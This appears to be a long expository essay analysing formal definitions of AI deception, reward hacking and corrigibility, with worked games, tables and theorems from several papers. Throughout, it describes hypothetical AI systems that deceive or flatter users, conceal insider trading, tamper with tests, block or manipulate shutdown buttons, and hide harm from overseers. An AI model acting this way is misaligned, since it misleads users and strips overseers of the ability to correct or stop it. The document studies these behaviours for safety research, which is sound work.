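Researchers have proposed several formal definitions of deception and reward hacking, which they use to test and sometimes train AI systems. Deception is harder to define because people disagree about whether it requires an intention to mislead and whether an AI system can have one.

### Deception with and without intent

In 2023 the AI researcher Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues proposed a definition that requires intent. They started from a traditional philosophical account, on which deceiving someone means intentionally causing them to have a false belief that you don't hold yourself. To make this exact they used structural causal games, which are diagrams of chance events, agents' decisions and agents' payoffs, with arrows showing what influences what. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting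 and Mitigating AI Deception*, restate the definition in three parts:

- **Belief.** An agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it had observed that the proposition is true, and would have acted differently if it had observed that the proposition is false.
- **Intention.** An agent intends an outcome if it would be just as happy with some other policy (a rule for choosing actions) once that outcome was certain to happen anyway.
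- **Deception.** S deceives T about a proposition if S intentionally causes T's decision, T falsely believes the proposition, and S does not believe it.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) illustrates this idea of intention with Bob, who burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. If the money were certain to arrive anyway, Bob would no longer want to start the fire, so he intends to get the money. If the car were certain to burn anyway, he would still want to start the fire, so he does not intend to destroy the car.

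Sahbane and colleagues apply the whole definition to a small war game. S is strong with probability 0.9 and otherwise weak, and T cannot see which. S defends or retreats, and T then decides whether to attack. T wants to attack only if S is weak. S gets 2 points if T does not attack, plus 1 point for defending if strong or retreating if weak.

If a weak S retreats, it reveals its weakness, so T attacks and S gets 1. If it defends, T does not attack and S gets 2, so a weak S defends. T then believes that S is strong, because T acts as it would if it had observed that S was strong, and would have attacked if it had observed that S was weak. S intends to prevent the attack, because if T were certain not to attack, a weak S would retreat instead and get 3. S does not believe that it is strong, because it defends whether it is strong or weak. All the conditions for deception hold, so a weak S deceives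 T.

The survey *AI Deception* (2025) gives a functional definition, which leaves out intention and looks at effects. It follows biologists' work on animal signals. A signal is deceptive if:

- the receiver's action gives the signaller an actual or potential benefit;
- the action is a rational response to what the receiver believes; and
- that belief does not match the signaller's own.

The survey also lists three signs that distinguish deception from lucky mistakes. The signal becomes more likely the more it benefits the signaller, it recurs in similar situations, and it affects what the receiver believes and does.

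This definition doesn't refer to what an AI system intends, but it still refers to what the system believes. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) explains that this is a problem with language models because changing the context easily changes a model's beliefs, and a model may take a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. To avoid assumptions about beliefs, *The Secret Agenda* (2025) defines deception by observable features of the output, such as whether it appears strategically misleading. This definition is easier to apply, but it makes a confused model hard to distinguish from a dishonest one.

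### Four test cases

| Case | Definition requiring intent | Functional definition |
|---|---|---|
| Honest error | Not deception | Not deception, unless the three signs override the definition |
| Bluff in a game | Deception | Deception |
| Misleading truth | Deception | Deception |
| Flattery learned in training | Depends on how we test for intention | Deception, if the model's own opinion is lower than its praise |

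A model tells a user that a museum opens on Mondays because its training data are out of date. If the model believes this too, neither definition counts the answer as deception. But suppose the model has picked up a comforting misconception about diet from many websites, and users give it better ratings when it repeats this. The mistake now recurs, benefits the model and changes what people believe. According to the survey, we can treat a hallucination (an AI system's fabricated or unsupported output) with all three signs as a form of deception without inferring intent. That overgenerates, because a model that shares a popular mistake is not deceiving anyone. We could avoid this by requiring the condition about the signaller's belief, but then we would have to find out what the model believes.

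Both definitions count bluffing as deception, including the weak side's defence in the war game. This seems right, because poker players deceive each other even though none of them can complain about it.

The war game does reveal a weakness in the intent-based definition. T knows that there is a 10% chance that S is weak, yet on this definition T believes that S is strong. The same account of belief can classify honesty as deception. Suppose a mother truthfully tells her daughter that there is a 30% chance of rain, to get her to take an umbrella. The daughter takes it, and the day stays dry. She would also have taken it if she had foreseen rain, and would have left it at home if she had foreseen a dry day, so by the definition she falsely believed that it would rain. Her mother intended her to take the umbrella and did not believe that it would rain, or she would have said so. All three conditions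 for deception hold, but the mother did not deceive her daughter. The functional definition handles this case correctly, because both of them think that the chance of rain is 30%.

A man selling a house says, "The cellar has been dry for as long as I've owned the place." He bought the house a month ago, during a drought, and knows the cellar floods every winter. Both definitions count this as deception even though his statement is true. A definition that required a false statement would exclude it.

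The two definitions disagree if the story changes slightly. The seller thinks that the roof leaks and says that it is sound, but a neighbour has repaired it without telling him, so the buyer's belief is true. On the intent-based definition, the seller has only tried to deceive. The survey's condition counts the attempt as deception, because it compares the buyer's belief with the seller's and explicitly allows the buyer's belief to be true. The intent-based definition fits ordinary usage better here, and the survey itself describes deception elsewhere as causing false beliefs.

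The functional definition can also undergenerate. A surgeon who tells a frightened patient that a dangerous operation is routine, purely for the patient's sake, deceives the patient without gaining anything. We could count the patient's calm as a benefit to the surgeon, but "benefit" would then be as hard to apply as it was in Chen's definition of intelligence.

A model trained on people's ratings may learn that praise earns high marks and start praising poor essays. *AI Deception* lists such sycophancy as a kind of deception. To apply the intent-based definition, we have to ask whether the model would still flatter people if high marks were certain. If we retrained it with marks that do not depend on its answers, it would probably never learn to flatter. If we instead told the already trained model that this user always gives full marks, it might keep flattering out of habit.

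These tests can disagree because they treat different things as the agent. Ward and colleagues show that their behavioural test for intention agrees with a definition based on the agent's own beliefs and utility, assuming the agent is robustly optimal (roughly, it still finds the best policy when circumstances change) and adapts only to gain utility. A model that flatters from habit does not meet that assumption.

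### One word for two concepts

If asked whether the flattering model deceives its users, a person may want to answer both yes and no. The model regularly misleads them in a way that benefits it, but it may not be trying to mislead them. These longer descriptions remove the hesitation, as longer descriptions did for "confirmed" in Popper's die example, so "deception" probably covers two explicanda.

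Functional and intent-based definitions are useful for different purposes. A company that wants to know whether customers end up misinformed can use a functional definition without considering the model's reasons. Intent matters more for predicting what a model will do next, because a system that misleads people to get a result will probably look for another way to get it when the old one stops working. Shkolnikov (2026) similarly argues in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* that a broad behavioural definition can be useful for classifying risks but is too coarse to explain why a model produced an output.

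Shkolnikov's main example is a system that flips one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time, it trades and conceals the trade. Nothing in the system selects concealment because of its effect on anyone, so it would be odd to call the system deceptive. This is a good counterexample to a definition that judges single outputs. If we also require the three signs, the survey's definition doesn't count the system as deceptive, because it is no more likely to deny trading when it has traded than when it hasn't.

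Lawyers may need another definition. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, proposed one for the European Union's AI law that requires both intent and likely significant harm. It excludes a bluff in a friendly game, which is sensible for a legal prohibition. A safety researcher would find it too narrow, because they want to know if a model lies in a test even when the lie is harmless.

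### Applying the definitions to models

Sahbane and colleagues trained simple agents on the war game and a reporting game. In the reporting game, S sees a number from 0 to 2 and sends a report to T, who bets on the number. S usually gains when T bets correctly, but one time in ten S gains more if T bets on the next number in the cycle. Without safeguards, S learned to deceive T in both games. The researchers then added a "shield", a program that checks each new policy against the definition and rejects deceptive ones. With the shield, S learned the best honest policy in both games. The definition is therefore exact enough for a computer to apply, at least in games this small, where the program can check every situation.

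Language models are harder to test. Shkolnikov used two that anyone can download, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. In one experiment, a model plays a trading system that has used a secret tip and must then say whether it received non-public information. Shkolnikov varied whether the manager receiving the answer already knew about the tip. When the manager did not know, the preference for concealment was 33 percentage points higher for Gemma and 13 points higher for Qwen.

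This comes close to the test for intention, since it varies whether an answer can mislead anyone and checks whether the answer changes. But the differences depended heavily on wording, which the averages don't show. They were 59 and 25 points with positively framed questions, and only 8 and 1 with negatively framed ones. If this is an intention to mislead, it is much less stable than most human intentions.

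In another experiment, on belief, Shkolnikov gave the models ten numbered options and told them to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". When asked later which they had chosen, they gave answers spread across all ten. When the prompt fixed the secret choice, they assigned that choice about 99.9% of the probability. So a model's later report of a choice does not show that it had made the choice earlier.

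*Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) defines deception by a language model as a deliberate attempt to create or maintain a belief that the model itself considers false. The paper tests what the model considers false by asking it an easier question afterwards. Shkolnikov objects that the reply shows only what the model favours after the easier question. That is true, but the reply is still some evidence when the question is about a fact, because a model can have information about a fact before anyone asks. In the secret-choice experiment, there was nothing to report. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) reasonably recommends that researchers be cautious about using the word "deception" unless they can show that the model kept an accurate picture of the truth while misleading someone.

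*Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) measures deception by its effect on the listener's beliefs. The measure, belief misalignment, is how much further those beliefs are from the truth at the end of a conversation than at the start, divided by the number of remarks the speaker made. Suppose a house has neither a garage nor a garden, and a buyer gives each a probability of 0.5. The buyer's total error is 1. After two remarks from the seller, the buyer gives the garage 0.9 and the garden still 0.5. The error is now 1.4, so the score is 0.4 divided by 2, or 0.2.

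Twenty people rated how deceptive 60 dialogues were, and the researchers compared these ratings with five measures. A language model supplied the judgements and the estimates of the listener's beliefs.

| Measure | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|
| How far the listener's beliefs moved away from the truth | 0.788 |
| How far the listener's beliefs moved in any direction | 0.738 |
| Share of remarks judged deceptive | 0.672 |
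| Share of remarks judged false | 0.609 |
| Average rating of each remark's deceptiveness | 0.584 |

Belief misalignment correlated best with the ratings, but a measure of belief change in any direction did almost as well, even though it would count good teaching as deception. This shows that a high correlation can prove little. The dialogues evidently included too few of the cases on which the two measures disagree. The speaker in the researchers' set-up also observes the true facts, so the ratings are little evidence of whether people would call a speaker's honest error deceptive. Belief misalignment does count honest errors as deception, and it gives a score of zero to a seller who notices that the buyer wrongly expects a garage and keeps quiet.

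### Defining reward hacking

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. Designers can rarely write down exactly what they want, so they use a proxy reward that they hope will produce it. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes reward hacking as finding an effective but unintended way to obtain reward. Sometimes the reward itself is flawed, as when a boat in a racing game circles to collect bonuses instead of finishing the race. Sometimes the reward is reasonable but the system exploits a bug in its environment. The boundary between these two cases is fuzzy because the reward and the environment together define the task.

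*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. A policy's value is its expected total reward, usually with later rewards counting for less. Two reward functions are hackable if, for some pair of policies, the first policy has a higher value than the second under one function and a lower value under the other. Otherwise they are unhackable. The definition covers both kinds of reward hacking because it depends only on whether the proxy and the true reward ever rank two policies in opposite orders.

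Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where the true reward for cleaning each room is 1. A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and bedroom but 0 for the kitchen is unhackable if the robot can clean any set of rooms. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms.

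If the robot can also act at random, it could clean the kitchen every time and the bedroom half the time. This policy is worth 1.5 on average but scores 0.5 on the proxy that ignores the kitchen. Cleaning only the attic is worth 1 and scores 1. The proxy ranks the worse policy higher, so the pair is now hackable.

A simpler example shows what is happening. A system makes one choice among three actions:

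| Action | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 |
| B | 1 | 1.5 |
| C | 0 | 0 |

Both rewards rank A above B and B above C. But a policy that takes A 55% of the time and C 45% of the time has a value of 0.55 × 2 = 1.1 on both. Switching from that policy to B raises the proxy from 1.1 to 1.5 and lowers the true reward from 1.1 to 1. The same is true of any mixture of A and C that takes A between 50% and 75% of the time, so the rewards are hackable.

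### The unhackability theorem

Skalse and colleagues proved that hackability is almost unavoidable. Over the set of all stochastic policies, which may choose actions at random, two reward functions are unhackable only if one of them gives every policy the same value or both rank all policies in the same order.

The argument is easiest when the system may randomly pick a whole policy at the start and then stick to it:

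1. Suppose two non-trivial rewards are unhackable. Then some policy is best by both, and another is worst by both.
2. Take any other policy. Some mixture of best and worst has the same true value as this policy, and some mixture has the same proxy value.
3. If these mixtures differ, a mixture between them is better than the policy by one reward and worse by the other. That would make the rewards hackable.
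4. So the mixtures are the same for every policy, and the two rewards rank all policies alike.

In the example, B has the same value as a 50/50 mixture of A and C under the true reward, but the same value as a 75/25 mixture under the proxy. The 55/45 policy lies between these two mixtures.

Stationary policies, which choose each action from the current situation alone, need a different argument, because flipping one coin to decide which end of a corridor to walk to is not the same as flipping a coin at every step. Skalse and colleagues show that the result still holds for any set of stationary policies that contains an open set (roughly, a policy together with all small changes to its probabilities). The policies with near-optimal proxy scores include such a set, so the result still applies when policies with low proxy scores are ignored.

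With finitely many policies, there do exist unhackable pairs that are neither equivalent nor trivial. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found that this second theorem needs an extra condition, which excludes cases where the policies are too similar in a certain geometric sense. The simplest exception has only two policies, one truly better than the other. A proxy must either rank them correctly, which makes it equivalent, reverse them, which makes it hackable, or rate them equal, which makes it trivial.

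### Whether the definition is too strict

The theorem is good evidence that the definition is fruitful in Carnap's sense, since nobody could have proved such a general statement about the informal concept. The theorem also implies that designers can't guarantee the absence of reward hacking just by choosing a better imperfect reward, so they have to restrict the possible policies or limit how hard the system optimises. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds to the evidence by extending the definition from mistaken rewards to mistaken models of how the environment works, and by deriving the original theorem as a special case of a more general one.

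However, the definition counts too many proxies as hackable to sort good proxies from bad ones. It classifies the rewards in the A, B and C example as hackable, even though a system that fully optimises the proxy will choose A, which is also best by the true reward. Skalse and colleagues call the definition "arguably too strict". They point out that it treats a policy with a high true reward and a low proxy score the same as one with a low true reward and a high proxy score, although the first is much less worrying. For example, a solution to climate change might have a high true reward and a low score on a dishwashing proxy, but a robot learning to wash dishes is unlikely to stumble on one.

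They suggest ignoring pairs of policies whose true values differ by no more than a chosen amount. In the three-action example, raising the proxy can never lower the true reward by as much as 0.5, so with an allowance of 0.5 the two reward functions would be unhackable. Someone still has to decide how large a loss to tolerate, and that depends on what the system is for.

### A definition based on correlation

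In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) start from two requirements for a definition of reward hacking. First, it should apply only to reasonable proxies. Training a system on the exact opposite of the true reward will produce a terrible result, but not reward hacking, because nobody would have called that reward a proxy. Second, the definition should specify how bad the outcome has to be.

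The definition uses a base policy, such as typical human driving or a chatbot before its final training. A proxy counts as reasonable if it correlates positively with the true reward over the situations and actions that the base policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. The proxy is hackable if this happens with a policy that is optimal for the proxy.

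If the base policy takes A, B and C equally often, the correlation between the rewards is about 0.96, so the proxy is reasonable. The policy that maximises the proxy always takes A and has a true value of 2, compared with 1 for the base policy. The proxy is therefore not hackable, which agrees with ordinary judgement. If we add an action D that the base policy never takes, with a proxy reward of 3 and a true reward of −5, the correlation stays the same. But a system that optimises the proxy will now choose D, which makes the proxy hackable.

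Laidlaw and colleagues found the same pattern in four realistic simulations and a simple grid world. In the traffic simulation, a few automated cars share the road with human drivers. Average speed is a reasonable proxy for short journey times because the two are correlated when people drive normally. Cars trained to maximize average speed learned to block the motorway's on-ramps, which let traffic on the motorway go faster while other drivers waited indefinitely. The table gives true rewards (higher is better), and the last column is for systems that were penalized for straying from the base policy.

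| Task | Base policy | Trained on the proxy | Proxy with a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 |

The penalty comes from a theorem, which is further evidence of fruitfulness. Let r be the correlation between the rewards under the base policy, and let σ and σ′ be the standard deviations of the true and proxy rewards. Let χ² be a measure of how far the new policy's behaviour is from the base policy's, which is zero when they are the same. Then:

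true gain ≥ (σ / r) × (proxy gain / σ′ − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

For a policy that always takes A, χ² is 2 and the proxy gain is about 0.83. The theorem guarantees a true gain of at least 0.5, and the actual gain is 1. For a policy that always takes B, the theorem guarantees only that the true value doesn't fall, and it stays at 1. The theorem does not cover D, which the base policy never takes. If the base policy took D very rarely, χ² would be so large that the guarantee would be useless.

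This definition is better than Skalse and colleagues' at picking out harmful proxies, but it can undergenerate. Suppose a coding model solves 10% of its tasks. After training on automated tests, it solves 15% and passes the rest by tampering with the tests. Most people would call the tampering reward hacking. But if the true reward is the share of tasks solved, the trained policy earns more of it than the base policy, so the definition doesn't count this as reward hacking. The same behaviour would count if the base policy had solved more than 15%. The result therefore depends on the choice of base policy, much as a Legg–Hutter intelligence score depends on the choice of reference machine.

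Under Skalse and colleagues' definition, the test is whether improving the proxy could ever make things worse, while under Laidlaw and colleagues' it is whether optimising the proxy leaves us worse off than before. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes the correlation-based definition as less strict and proves results under both, which seems wiser than insisting that only one is correct.

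### Training a system to satisfy a definition

Carnap required only that an explicatum be usable in most of the cases where people had used the explicandum. That is often enough for sorting cases that arise without optimization, but not when someone trains a system to score well by the definition, because training may lead the system to behave in ways where the explicatum and explicandum differ.

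Suppose a measure of honesty judges 9,999 of every 10,000 answers correctly. Someone who checks a single answer will rarely find a mistake. But a process that compares a million answers and keeps the one with the highest score will include about a hundred misjudged answers in its comparison. If one of them is dishonest and has the highest score, the process will keep it.

Abdulhai and colleagues' measure has an exception of this kind. Suppose a buyer gives each of four features of a house a probability of 0.5, for a total error of 2. The seller convinces the buyer of the truth about three minor features and of one falsehood, that the house has never flooded. The buyer's error is now 0 on each of the three minor features and 1 on flooding, so the total has fallen from 2 to 1. By this measure the seller has made the buyer better informed, even if flooding matters far more than the other three.

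The researchers also trained a model to score well on the measure. In house sales, its belief misalignment was 0.11, compared with 0.49 for a standard version of the same model, a reduction of 77.6%. Its task success was 0.40, compared with 0.53. Because they used the same measure for training and evaluation, the result doesn't show whether the model became more honest or learned to mix lies with enough harmless truths. New human ratings of the trained model's conversations would help to settle this.

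The alignment researcher John Wentworth thinks that some concepts have definitions without such exceptions. He calls these "true names", meaning mathematical definitions that still work when someone optimises very hard for them. His online post *Why Agent Foundations?* uses this idea to explain why some researchers think alignment depends on seemingly philosophical questions, such as what it means for part of the world to optimise something. If ordinary proxies fail under optimisation, we need definitions that don't, and finding them requires understanding the concepts involved.

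Wentworth's example is mutual information, which measures how much we learn about one quantity by observing another. Suppose a program holds a secret number that is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, and we want its output to reveal nothing about it. If we train the program to make the correlation between secret and output zero, it could learn to output the square of the secret. The correlation is then zero, but an output of 0 reveals the secret and an output of 1 rules out 0, so the mutual information is about 0.92 bits. If we could make the mutual information zero, the output would be independent of the secret, and no encoding could reveal anything about it.

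This example convincingly shows the difference between a proxy and a definition that captures what we want. It also shows that precision isn't enough, because correlation is precisely defined too. But commenters on *Why Agent Foundations?* raised two good objections. One is that engineering plans need achievable tolerances, since nobody has perfect mathematical knowledge of real hardware. Similarly, a training program usually has only an estimate of the mutual information, and the system might learn to exploit errors in that estimate.

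The other objection is that we can't tell from one example whether perfect proxies are generally available, so we should look at several. Turing's definition of computability is another candidate, since nobody has found an exception to it since 1936. But computability and the concept in the earlier example were both unusually sharp once people had said what they meant by them. Deception may not be, and every definition of it considered here has a counterexample that can be found without much optimisation.

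We can also limit the optimisation instead of perfecting the definition. The penalty in Laidlaw and colleagues' experiments keeps a system close to behaviour on which the proxy is known to work. In all five tasks the penalised systems did better than the base policy, but the researchers chose the strength of the penalty using the true reward, which designers usually can't measure. In the chatbot task, the "true" reward was itself a larger reward model, which the researchers found a system could also hack with enough optimisation.

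If we train a system to avoid deception, a definition that leaves out some deceptive acts is dangerous, while one that wrongly includes some innocent acts only makes the system less useful. Sahbane and colleagues tested an extreme case of the second error by training S as though its actions had no influence on T's decision. S then had no reason to deceive T, and in the war game it learned the best honest policy. In the reporting game it learned nothing, because it could earn a reward only by influencing T.

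## Attempting to squeeze an alignment property: human control over shutdown

Nobody appears to have published a squeezing argument for an alignment property, meaning a property intended to keep an AI system acting as people want, so the attempt below is only an illustration. The property it considers is that an AI system leaves people able to stop it. This is a good candidate because researchers have already proposed several formal definitions of it and proved how some of them are related.

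### The informal concept

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, called an AI system corrigible if it "tolerates or assists many forms of outside correction". They said that this includes at least the following:

- It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
- It does not attempt to manipulate or deceive them.
- It tends to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons, or at least reports that they have broken.
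- It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it changes itself or creates new systems.

The words "at least" leave the list open. Arbital, an online reference work, describes a stronger form in which the system would rebuild a shutdown button that someone had destroyed.

Soares and colleagues focused on shutdown because it is the simplest kind of correction. In their model, an agent acts, the programmers either press a button or don't, and the agent acts again. The agent should shut down if the button is pressed, and should have no incentive to cause or prevent the press.

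It is hard to give an agent such incentives. Suppose an agent expects 10 points from its task if nobody presses the button, and there is a 20% chance that someone will. The agent can give up 1 point of the task's value to try to block the button, which lowers the chance of a press to 5%, or to try to press it, which raises the chance to 95%. The table shows the agent's expected points for three possible shutdown rewards.

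| Reward for shutting down | Leave the button | Block it | Press it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 8.55 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.05 | 9.95 |
| 20 | 12 | 9.55 | 19.45 |

If the reward for shutting down is low, the agent does best by blocking the button, and if it is high, the agent does best by pressing the button itself. Setting the reward equal to what the agent would get by continuing removes both incentives. But *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) points out that such an agent may have no incentive to preserve equipment that it uses only for shutting down, so it could leave the button alone and still fail the condition about repairs.

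### Carey and Everitt's definitions

Carey and Everitt also study an agent that acts, may receive a request to shut down, and acts again. They add a utility that measures how well things go for the human, with 0 as neutral. Their example is a chatbot trained to keep people talking. It might steer a conversation so that users don't ask it to stop, or open a new window when they do.

- **Obedience.** The agent would certainly shut down if the human requested it, even in situations where the human would not in fact make the request.
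- **Vigilance.** The human requests shutdown whenever, given what they know, the expected utility of letting the agent proceed is lower than that of shutting it down.
- **Caution.** Shutting the agent down would give an expected utility of at least 0.
- **Shutdown instructability.** The agent is obedient and cautious, and it ensures that the human is vigilant.
- **Shutdown alignment.** The agent shuts down whenever a vigilant human would have to request it, whether or not anyone does.
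- **Non-obstruction.** Even if the human's values and behaviour changed in certain specified ways, letting the agent run would be at least as good as shutting it down.

Without the caution requirement, an agent that had taken over a hospital's ventilators could count as obeying every request to shut down, because no sensible person would make one while patients depended on the agent.

Carey and Everitt prove that any shutdown instructable agent has an expected utility of at least 0. Whatever information the human has, if continuing looks at least as good as stopping, continuing loses nothing. If continuing looks worse, a vigilant human requests shutdown and an obedient agent stops. The result is therefore at least as good as always stopping, and caution guarantees that always stopping has an expected utility of at least 0. The same reasoning shows that every shutdown instructable agent is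 shutdown aligned.

Shutdown alignment does not imply obedience. Suppose half of a chatbot's users gain 1 unit of utility from talking to it and half lose 1. A chatbot that lets users decide and then obeys them has an expected utility of 1/2. Another chatbot manipulates each user into requesting the opposite of what they want, and then does the opposite of what they request. It has the same expected utility and is shutdown aligned, but it is not obedient. If users came to care mainly about being obeyed, this second chatbot would harm them, so shutdown alignment does not imply non-obstruction either.

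A shutdown-aligned agent must obey the requests that people actually make, and ensure vigilance, if it meets four further conditions: it is cautious, it does not always shut down, it can bring about its own shutdown, and it remains uncertain in a specified way about what the human wants. This result does not apply to the manipulative chatbot, because each request reveals exactly what the user wants.

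### A theorem without good bridging premises

Carey and Everitt's most useful result for a squeeze is an equivalence. They prove that an agent is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if it is non-obstructive under all changes to the human's values and behaviour that preserve vigilance. We could use obedience with vigilance as the narrow concept and this kind of non-obstruction as the wide one. The theorem would then close the squeeze, if both bridging premises were true:

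- If an agent is obedient and ensures vigilance, people control whether it shuts down.
- If people control whether an agent shuts down, it is non-obstructive under these changes.

The agent running the ventilators is a counterexample to the first premise, at least if control requires being able to stop the agent without disaster. We could add caution to the narrow concept, but then the theorem would no longer complete the squeezing argument, because non-obstruction doesn't require caution.

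The second premise has a more ordinary counterexample. An overseer falls asleep beside a working shutdown button, and the agent would stop at once if anyone pressed it. The overseer is not vigilant, so by the theorem the agent is obstructive under some change. Yet the agent has done nothing to take control away. Carey and Everitt defend their strict requirement by saying that any lapse in vigilance leaves possible situations where the human suffers from failing to control the agent. That is a good reason to want vigilance, but it doesn't show that people lose control whenever they stop paying attention.

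### Proposals from 2025 and 2026

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) describes an agent that adds up five weighted scores. In order of priority, they reward waiting for human approval, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing the task. The gaps between the weights are meant to stop a lower priority from outweighing a higher one.

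Suppose the weights are 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1, and the task score ranges from −1 to 1. Waiting for approval earns 7, while acting without it earns −7, a difference of 14. Lying, irreversible effects and the task can together change the total by at most 8 + 3 + 2 = 13, so the agent waits.

The off switch makes no difference to this sum, because of a flaw in how Nayebi defines a working switch. Under the definition, a switch works in a given situation if the agent reaches a shutdown state after waiting and then receiving an "off" command. But the set of shutdown states includes every state that follows such a command. Suppose someone has cut the wire, so that the agent keeps running after the command. Its new state still counts as a shutdown state, so the broken switch counts as working. The definition therefore overgenerates, because it counts every switch as working. We can repair it by specifying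 the shutdown states separately, but then we have to say what it means for an agent to be shut down.

The truthfulness score also leaves a gap, because it only requires each sentence to be true. The agent can still influence the human by choosing which truths to mention, as the man selling the house with the flooding cellar did.

Nayebi extends the guarantee to many rounds, to agents that create other agents, and to scores that the agent has learned only approximately, but this theorem needs strong assumptions. Let γ be the fraction of its value that a reward keeps when it is delayed by one round. The theorem requires a safety margin, which is always smaller than the fourth weight, to exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times a total that includes the four largest weights. That total is more than four times the fourth weight, so 8γ/(1 − γ) must be less than 1, and γ must be less than 1/9. The theorem therefore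 covers only very short-sighted agents, but agents that plan ahead are the most likely to resist shutdown. Over ten rounds, the bound on the probability of failure also multiplies the ratio of the agent's errors to the remaining margins by more than 400 million.

Two of Nayebi's other results are more useful here. Corrigibility and benefit are logically independent, since a perfectly obedient agent can do harm if people approve the wrong actions. And no program can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility. Given any computer program, we can build an agent that misbehaves if and only if the program eventually stops. Deciding whether the agent ever misbehaves would then decide whether the program stops, which no program can do in every case. This limits what we can check, but corrigibility can still have an exact definition, just as "this program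 eventually stops" has an exact meaning.

In *Corrigibility Transformation*, Hudson (2025) defines corrigibility as a property of goals. A goal is corrigible if a guarantee that it would survive requested updates would never change which actions best achieve it. Shutting the agent down counts as an update.

In Hudson's example, an agent heading for a target must cross a tile that may trigger a shutdown request, and it can make a detour to disable such requests. Suppose going straight to the target and refusing any request is worth 10, making the detour is worth 9, and going straight and accepting requests is worth 6. Hudson gives the agent a way to refuse requests without penalty, then rewards each route with what it would be worth if the agent refused, plus a small bonus for accepting. Going straight and accepting now earns 10 plus the bonus, more than any alternative.

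Hudson proves that this method produces a corrigible goal from any original goal that isn't partly about which goals the agent has. Unlike Nayebi's agent, the resulting agent doesn't have to ask permission before acting. But the definition covers only requests sent through designated channels, so it gives no assurance to someone who has to unplug the agent. The method also gives the agent no reason to avoid preventing requests when it can do so without sacrificing anything.

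### A toy squeeze with six policies

Good bridging premises are easier to find in a much simpler setting. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) considers situations in which an agent can leave a shutdown button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one, and this choice affects only the chance of a press. Thornley's agent always shuts down when someone presses the button. If we also let it choose between stopping and continuing after a press, there are six policies. The chances below are the ones used earlier.

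| First action | If the button is pressed | Chance of a press | Stops when pressed | Stops when pressed and leaves the button alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave | Stop | 20% | Yes | Yes |
| Leave | Continue | 20% | No | No |
| Block | Stop | 5% | Yes | No |
| Block | Continue | 5% | No | No |
| Press | Stop | 95% | Yes | No |
| Press | Continue | 95% | No | No |

Let the informal concept be that people decide whether the agent stops. The narrow concept, "stops when pressed and leaves the button alone", admits one policy. It is clearly sufficient in this setting because the agent has no other way to interfere. The wide concept, "stops when pressed", admits three policies. It is clearly necessary because if an agent ignores the button, people can't decide whether it stops.

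"Stops when pressed" has to mean that the agent would stop if someone pressed the button, as in Carey and Everitt's definition of obedience. Otherwise, an agent that kept anyone from ever pressing the button would meet the condition even if it intended to ignore every press.

Two policies fall between the bounds. One agent blocks the button but stops if a press gets through, and the other presses the button and stops. We can exclude both by adding another necessary condition to the wide concept, that the agent does not change the chance of a press. Only the agent that leaves the button alone keeps the chance at 20%. The wide concept now admits only the policy that the narrow concept admits, so the two bounds coincide.

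This is a valid squeezing argument, but it proves very little. The proof of its theorem only checks six rows. In this setting, "does not change the chance of a press" means almost the same as "leaves the button alone", so the argument is like setting both limits for "tall" at six feet. The hard part is justifying the premise that the new condition is necessary.

### How a richer setting reopens the gap

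Suppose a cat can walk across the desk where the shutdown button is. Each day there is a 15% chance that a person will press the button and a 5% chance that the cat will, never both. The agent puts a hinged cover over the button that people can lift and the cat can't. The chance of a press falls from 20% to 15%, but people have as much control as before, or more, since the cat can no longer press the button. So keeping the chance of a press constant is not necessary for human control. Soares and colleagues want agents to repair a broken button, which changes the chance too.

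Advice causes the same problem. An agent that finds a fault in its own plans and honestly reports it makes a press more likely. Soares and colleagues give an example in which an agent makes a press less likely without manipulating anybody. The agent takes extra care to ensure that a new subagent is corrigible, which helps convince the programmers that the agent is corrigible too. Soares and colleagues therefore warn that accepting a loss to make a press less likely is neither necessary nor sufficient for manipulation.

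An agent can also take control away from people without changing the chance of a press. Suppose the agent is about to do something harmful on one day in ten, and people notice and press the button on exactly those days. The agent then starts hiding the harm, so nobody presses the button, and presses it itself on a random one day in ten. It still stops whenever the button is pressed, and the chance of a press is still 10%. But it now stops on only one harmful day in ten instead of all of them.

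A reader made a more drastic version of this point in the online discussion of Thornley's paper, *The shutdown problem three theorems*. The reader argued that an AI system told to keep the chance of a shutdown button press constant might kill everyone and replace them with a random number generator, because human reactions are the main thing that could change that chance. The reader thought we should instead preserve the causal link between bad outcomes and button presses. Thornley agreed that agents should not keep the chance constant in all situations, and replied that the requirement applies only where the agent can influence nothing but the chance of a press.

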